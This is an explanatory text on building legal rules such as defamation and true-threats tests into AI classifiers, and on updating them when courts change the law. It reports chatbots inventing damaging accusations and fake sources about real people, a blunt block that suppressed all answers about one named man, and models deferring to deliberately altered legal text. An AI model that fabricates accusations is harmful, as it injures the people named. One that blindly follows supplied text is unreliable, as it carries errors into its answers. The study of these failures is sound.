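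Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A rule that banned all mention of real people would produce almost perfect agreement, but it would be a terrible rule. He and colleagues acknowledge that a rule rewritten by their method may not match what its author intended. A more useful test for legal rules would compare a reworded general rule with one that lists the elements of defamation. It would use only conversations about accusations, with answers from lawyers.

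### When the model makes the accusation

In the cases so far, the user wants to say something and the model helps. A chatbot can also make a false accusation that nobody asked for, and a court may then hold its developer responsible rather than the user.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains how language models come to make false claims about people. A model predicts likely words, which works well for people who appear often in its training data, such as Richard Nixon. For less famous people, it may combine facts that merely tend to occur together. GPT-3.5 wrongly stated that Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he has written articles on the subject. Models can also invent quotations and newspaper articles, which make a false accusation look well sourced.

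American courts would first have to decide whether the case falls under Section 230, which generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Henderson and colleagues argue that the answer depends on how the system works, such as whether it only quotes other people's pages or composes new sentences. They oppose blanket immunity for AI companies but also warn against making the companies liable for everything their models produce.

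In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court applied the elements of defamation to a chatbot's answer. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. The summary included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host who had no part in the lawsuit, had embezzled the group's money. The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, and he had the real complaint. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been careless, let alone the greater degree of fault that a public figure must prove. The court also found that Walters had suffered no damage, since Riehl checked the claim and didn't publish it.

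The ruling shows that a court can apply existing law to a chatbot. This supports *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), which argues that general legal principles can deal with AI, and that laws written for one technology tend to age badly and favour established companies. But Walters had an unusually weak case. A job applicant would have a much stronger one if an employer asked a chatbot about her, believed a false answer and rejected her. She would have suffered a real loss, and as a private person she would need to prove less fault.

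She would still have to prove some fault, which is difficult because probably nobody at the company knew the model would produce that sentence. A court would instead have to look at what the company knew about such errors and what it did to prevent them. The position changes once someone reports a false statement. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. He alleged that the falsehoods continued after he complained. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. In October he sued Google over its models' false accusations that he had committed sexual crimes. A settlement sets no precedent, but a company that has read a complaint and does nothing can no longer say it was unaware of the problem.

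In 2026 a German court ruled that Google is responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. The setting differs from *Walters* because a person who searches for a name may read the summary without having asked for an accusation or opened any source. German law also makes it easier to stop a false statement, because a claimant seeking only an order against repeating it does not have to prove fault. A developer that based its rules on the American standard for public figures could therefore comply with the law in Georgia and still lose a case in Germany.

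The developer should set a stricter rule than American law does for statements the model makes itself. The model shouldn't state a damaging fact about a named person unless it has a supporting source, and it should say so when it finds none. That rule doesn't depend on anyone's mental state, and a model with a search tool can follow it in most cases. The developer also needs a way for people to report false statements, and staff who can correct them.

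A crude correction to a model can block true statements as well as false ones. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over ChatGPT output that said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose the bribes. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT's answers broke off just before his name. This prevented the false accusation, but it also blocked accurate answers about him and about anyone else named Brian Hood.

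## What has to change when a court changes the rule?

Anyone who builds a legal test into a classifier, or into a model's own rules, has to update it when courts change the test. Until the Supreme Court decided *Counterman v. Colorado* on 27 June 2023, a Colorado jury could convict a man over threatening messages without considering whether he realised how they sounded. After the decision, some of the same messages needed a different label.

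### Two kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time, either in the messages a classifier receives or in the rule for labelling them. New slang changes the messages. For example, the training data for a classifier built in 2020 probably didn't include "86 47". A ruling like *Counterman* changes the rule. If *x* is a message and *y* its label, slang changes P(*x*), how common each message is, while a ruling changes P(*y* | *x*), the probability that a given message belongs to the category. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, calls a change in the messages virtual drift and a change in the rule real drift.

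Slang can cause both. If "86" came to mean "kill" in everyday speech, the same photograph of seashells would need a different label even if no court had changed the rule.

The easiest way to monitor a classifier is to compare recent messages with older ones, because nobody has to label anything. This would detect a burst of new slang, but there was nothing for it to detect on 28 June 2023, when people's messages looked just like those of the week before. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states formally that, without labels, a monitor can detect a change in the rule only if the messages change too. In Oda's tests on artificial data, a detector that used only inputs missed every rule change that left the inputs unchanged.

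Detectors that track a model's mistakes caught many of the rule changes, but they also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. An operator who retrained after one of those alarms would have used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Oda's own monitor tracks messages and labels separately, and it made no mistakes in 40 runs. But it needs fresh labels, and when they arrived 1,000 examples late, it detected the rule change 1,000 examples later.

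Annotators follow a written specification, so when a court changes the rule, they keep applying the old one until somebody amends the specification. Their new labels still agree with the old model's predictions, so statistical monitoring won't detect the change, and somebody has to read the courts' decisions to find it.

### Relabelling after *Counterman*

Suppose a team had labelled 1,000 messages under Colorado's old objective test and judged that the state could punish the speaker for 200 of them. *Counterman* added an element:

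old rule: punishable = objectively threatening

new rule: punishable = objectively threatening AND at least reckless

A message that failed the old test must also fail the new one, so the 800 negative labels stand. Reviewers need to read only the 200 positives, and for each they ask one question: was the speaker at least reckless? (The label here is "punishable" because, under the majority's reasoning, a message can still be a true threat on its objective content alone.)

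Suppose the annotators answer "yes" for 40 messages, "no" for 10 and "cannot tell" for 150. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible because annotators rarely learn what a speaker knew. The ruling would then have overturned 10 labels and made 150 undetermined, leaving a team training a model with 40 firm positives instead of 200.

The classifier's scores would also be too high. If a calibrated model gave a message a 0.60 chance of being punishable under the old rule, and 80% of similar messages punishable under that rule also involve recklessness, the new probability is 0.60 × 0.80, or 0.48. The message would now fall below a threshold of 0.50. Platforms such as Meta, whose policies never included mental state as a criterion, don't need to relabel their data.

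A ruling that removes an element leaves every positive label unchanged but can make other messages positive. Suppose the Court came to accept Justice Amy Coney Barrett's dissent and dropped recklessness. The only negatives to change would be the 10 messages that the reviewers had just ruled out on recklessness alone. The 150 undetermined messages would also become positive. Because the answers are stored by element, a program could make all 160 changes without anyone rereading a message. If the team had kept only final labels, someone would have to go through all 810 negatives to find the 10.

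Stored answers are less useful if annotators stopped at the first "no". A message rejected for naming no particular target would have no answers to the later questions. If a court dropped the target requirement, the team would have to reread every such message to check whether it met the other requirements.

Many rulings redefine an element instead of adding or removing one. If the Fourth Circuit accepted that a leader's order to obedient followers can be a true threat, more messages would get a "yes" on the question about who will commit the violence. Reviewers would need to recheck only the messages that got a "no" or "unsettled" on that question and did not fail any other.

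Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, apply this method to images. Three models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settles each fact. A program then applies the written policy to those facts, so editing the policy relabels every image at once. All three models agreed on 97.5% of about 476,000 answers. Visible facts suit this method unusually well, though, and similar agreement is unlikely on whether a speaker was reckless.

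### From the ruling to a new version

A team first has to find the ruling. Language models can help search, but they can miss an opinion's legal effect. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) gave five models the full text of Supreme Court opinions that had overruled earlier decisions. The best model named the overruled cases correctly for 73% of 236 pairs. When asked directly whether one case had overruled the other, GPT-5 wrongly answered "no" 55 times. Current models should do better, but the dataset contained only explicit overrulings. It would have excluded *Counterman*, which ended Colorado's objective test without overruling any of the Court's own precedents.

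Next, a lawyer has to decide which courts the ruling binds. A Supreme Court decision on the First Amendment binds every American court, while a Fourth Circuit decision binds the federal trial courts in its region. Judge Moss's ruling on the "8647" flag binds no other judge, so it belongs in the specification as an example at most.

The lawyer also has to decide which messages the new rule applies to, because it can cover messages sent before the ruling. Billy Counterman sent his messages between 2014 and 2016, according to FindLaw's text of the opinions, and the Court applied its 2023 rule to them. When a statute changes, however, the law in force at the time of the events generally governs, with some exceptions. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test built from dated Thai court decisions, accordingly calls current law the wrong default for a dispute about a past event. It found that missing a repealed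 law hurt models' performance about three times as much as reading an amended one. Each labelled record should therefore include the dates of both the message and the rule.

Then someone amends the specification. For *Counterman* the edit is small, adding one question and one condition to the formula that combines the answers. A person should make the edit or at least check it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models merged amendments into a statute. They got the wording exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Some of the inexact versions may have meant the same as the correct text, but a lawyer would have to compare them to find out.

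After relabelling the affected records and updating the model, the team has to test it, and overall accuracy is a poor measure. In the example above, only 10 of the 850 messages that still have firm labels changed label. A model that still applied the rule from before *Counterman* would be right on the other 840, or 98.8%. The test set needs many more cases whose labels should change, such as a frightening message from someone who had misunderstood a foreign idiom. It also needs similar cases whose labels should not change, such as the same message from someone whom the recipient had already warned.

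The team should also check that edits which don't change the rule's meaning don't change the classifier's answers. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested four small commercial models that judge whether AI agents have behaved safely. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction, so the verdicts did depend on the policy. But rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation from rerunning the same prompt. For three of the four models, the most disruptive edit was moving the exceptions to the front. With a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording had no effect beyond that variation. Legal rules are full of exceptions, so a team that tidies its specification while adding a new element may not be able to tell which edit changed the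 results.

Finally, the team logs the version. An entry for the example might read: "Version 4. Adds recklessness (*Counterman v. Colorado*, 27 June 2023). All US courts. 200 records reviewed: 40 confirmed, 10 reversed, 150 undetermined." The entry should also include the approver's name and the test results. If every flag includes the version number, a user who challenges one can find out which rule the classifier applied. The team has to keep the old version available for messages it still governs.

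### Retrain the model or change its instructions?

If a team doesn't retrain a classifier, its accuracy on later cases may fall a long way. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained models to predict the outcomes of Ukrainian civil and commercial cases. A model trained on decisions from 2008 to 2013 had a macro-F1 of 68.2 (out of 100) on cases from those years, but 41.0 on cases from 2022 to 2026, after Russia's full-scale invasion. The later cases were also harder, since even a model trained on them reached only 59.1. So about nine of the 27 lost points reflect difficulty, and the other 18 or so reflect outdated training. Both the law and the disputes had changed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

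Retraining general-purpose models on each period in chronological order raised their scores on the newest cases by 16.5 to 19 points and did not lower their scores on the oldest. Training in reverse order, ending with the oldest cases, lowered their scores on the newest by 12 to 14 points. A team that keeps old data to classify old messages should therefore train on the new data last.

Retraining needs enough examples of the new distinction, and ten reversed labels won't teach a model to recognise recklessness. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose leaving the model fixed and relabelling a library of past cases. For each new post, their system finds the 16 most similar cases, discards any that are not similar enough, and takes a vote among the current labels of the rest. They labelled 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu for hostility between men and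 women, and kept 5,000 for the final test. A policy change that involved new exemptions altered 10,000 of the 50,000 labels. A conventionally trained model's average recall fell from 77% to 66%, and the case library's fell from 84% to 83%.

The comparison favours the library, because its cases had new labels and the trained model had apparently not learned from them. Updating the library also required someone to make roughly 8,000 new decisions, because a fifth of its 40,000 labels changed. An older system that also used an editable library, but left the final decision to a trained model, lost about as much as the conventional model did, perhaps because its trained model kept applying what it had learned under the old policy.

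A case library would suit a new exception for song lyrics better than it would suit the recklessness requirement in *Counterman*. Recklessness is hard to detect from a message's wording, so the library could contain two almost identical messages with opposite labels because only one of the senders had received a warning.

The quickest update is to edit the instructions of a model that reads its rules at run time, but the model may not follow the edit. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took messages that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the instructions while keeping the others, so the right answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%.

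Majumdar and colleagues found something similar when they tested Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on random Bluesky posts. It had an F1 of 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Training a model on one set of rules seems to make it harder to adapt to another.

Different training can reduce the problem. Song and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which the same picture is allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. On a test of such reversals, their model scored 72 out of 100, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 51. *SingGuard* (2026) describes creating similar training data by editing a rule, sometimes changing what it requires about intent, and working out the correct label again.

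For legal tests, the safest design is probably the logic tree described earlier, because software, rather than the model, combines the answers. After *Counterman*, the team would add a question and change the formula, but the model's answers about wording and target would stay the same. If a court later removed the element, the team would delete it from the formula, which would prevent a model trained on the old rule from continuing to apply it.

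### Do models know which law applies?

Experiments with statutes suggest that it is unreliable to simply tell a model to "apply current First Amendment law" and trust it to know what that law is, and that models can err in either direction.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests models on German provisions that changed after their training data ended. In one question, a tenant emails an objection to his landlord in February 2025. The email is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter at the end of 2024. Without help, ChatGPT-5.1 fully applied the right version of the law in 14% of 115 such questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 5%. Their answers seldom mentioned a gap in their knowledge, although Claude declined to answer 22 times. When a program took the date from the question and supplied only provisions in force on that date, the figures rose to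 between 70% and 75%. With web search, they were 17% for ChatGPT and 56% for Claude.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error. China replaced several older statutes with a Civil Code in 2021, but many later judgments concern earlier events, which the old statutes still govern. Nine models had to pick the right provision in the right version. All scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. The models could tell whether a provision came from the old statutes or the new code at least 88% of the time, so the low scores weren't due to ignorance of the old law. A weak hint about the timing of the law raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.50, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 0.1 with the same hint.

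A smaller Indian study, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), tested three chatbots on contract law. They answered 80% to 100% of questions on basic doctrine correctly, but only 50% to 70% of those on a 2018 amendment and related recent cases. The amendment was years old, so a training cutoff cannot explain the errors. However, the study asked only ten such questions. A model may favour whichever version of a rule its training text discusses most, and check the date only when something prompts it to, which would explain the results of all three experiments.

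*Counterman* is now more than three years old, and any current model's training data probably includes a great deal about it. The risk of error is greater with a ruling from last week, which the training data does not include, or with an old case from a country whose law has since changed. In both situations the operator should supply the rule and its dates.

Supplying the text of a new rule creates a risk that the model will follow errors in it. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) altered dates, scope and other details in extracts from European Union law before giving them to models. The models tended to follow the altered text rather than what they had learned in training, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. An operator wants a model to follow a new rule, but the same tendency will carry a wrong date in the specification into the labels.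 That is a good reason to have a second person check each version before anyone uses it.

### Preparing for a change that may not come

The *Sullivan* rule, known as the actual malice standard, may also change. It requires public officials and public figures who sue for defamation to prove knowing or reckless falsehood. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court passed up a chance to reconsider the standard when it declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's appeal in his defamation suit against CNN. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* (2026) reports that Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, responded by attacking the standard. Thomas argues that it has no basis in the Constitution's text, history or structure, and that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger defamation claims than other people.

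Techdirt, which strongly supports the standard, replies that the standard stops powerful people from burying their critics in expensive lawsuits. Its inference that the other seven justices have no interest in Thomas's project goes too far, because declining to hear an appeal decides nothing about the law, and a justice who stays silent has not endorsed the precedent. Still, it takes four votes to hear a case and five to change the rule, and only two justices, including Thomas, have supported the project here.

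If the Court abandoned actual malice, it would weaken the fault element of defamation, so some negative and undetermined labels could become positive. The affected labels would be those on false, harmful accusations about public figures by speakers who were careless but not reckless. A team can prepare by recording fault on a scale ("knew it was false", "reckless", "careless", "took reasonable care", "cannot tell") instead of recording only whether the speaker's fault met the *Sullivan* standard. It should record separately whether the person accused is a public figure.

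That preparation adds less than three hours per 1,000 accusations if the finer answer takes ten extra seconds. Rereading them all after a ruling, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours. The extra work therefore saves time on average if the chance of a change during the dataset's life is above roughly 3%, and a chance that high is hard to rule out for a dataset meant to last many years.

The threat specification should include a note about *Sullivan* too. Justice Elena Kagan borrowed the recklessness standard in *Counterman* partly from defamation law, so a ruling against *Sullivan* would weaken part of the reasoning behind that standard. Such a ruling would not by itself change the test for threats, but a lawyer should then watch for challenges to the test.

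Training a second model now, or flagging more criticism of officials in anticipation, would be a mistake because nobody knows what would replace actual malice. The Court might let each state choose its own standard, as it already does for private claimants, and one national label would then have to be replaced by many. Most accusations would remain undetermined under any of those standards, because annotators still wouldn't know whether the accusation was true, for example whether a mayor took a bribe.
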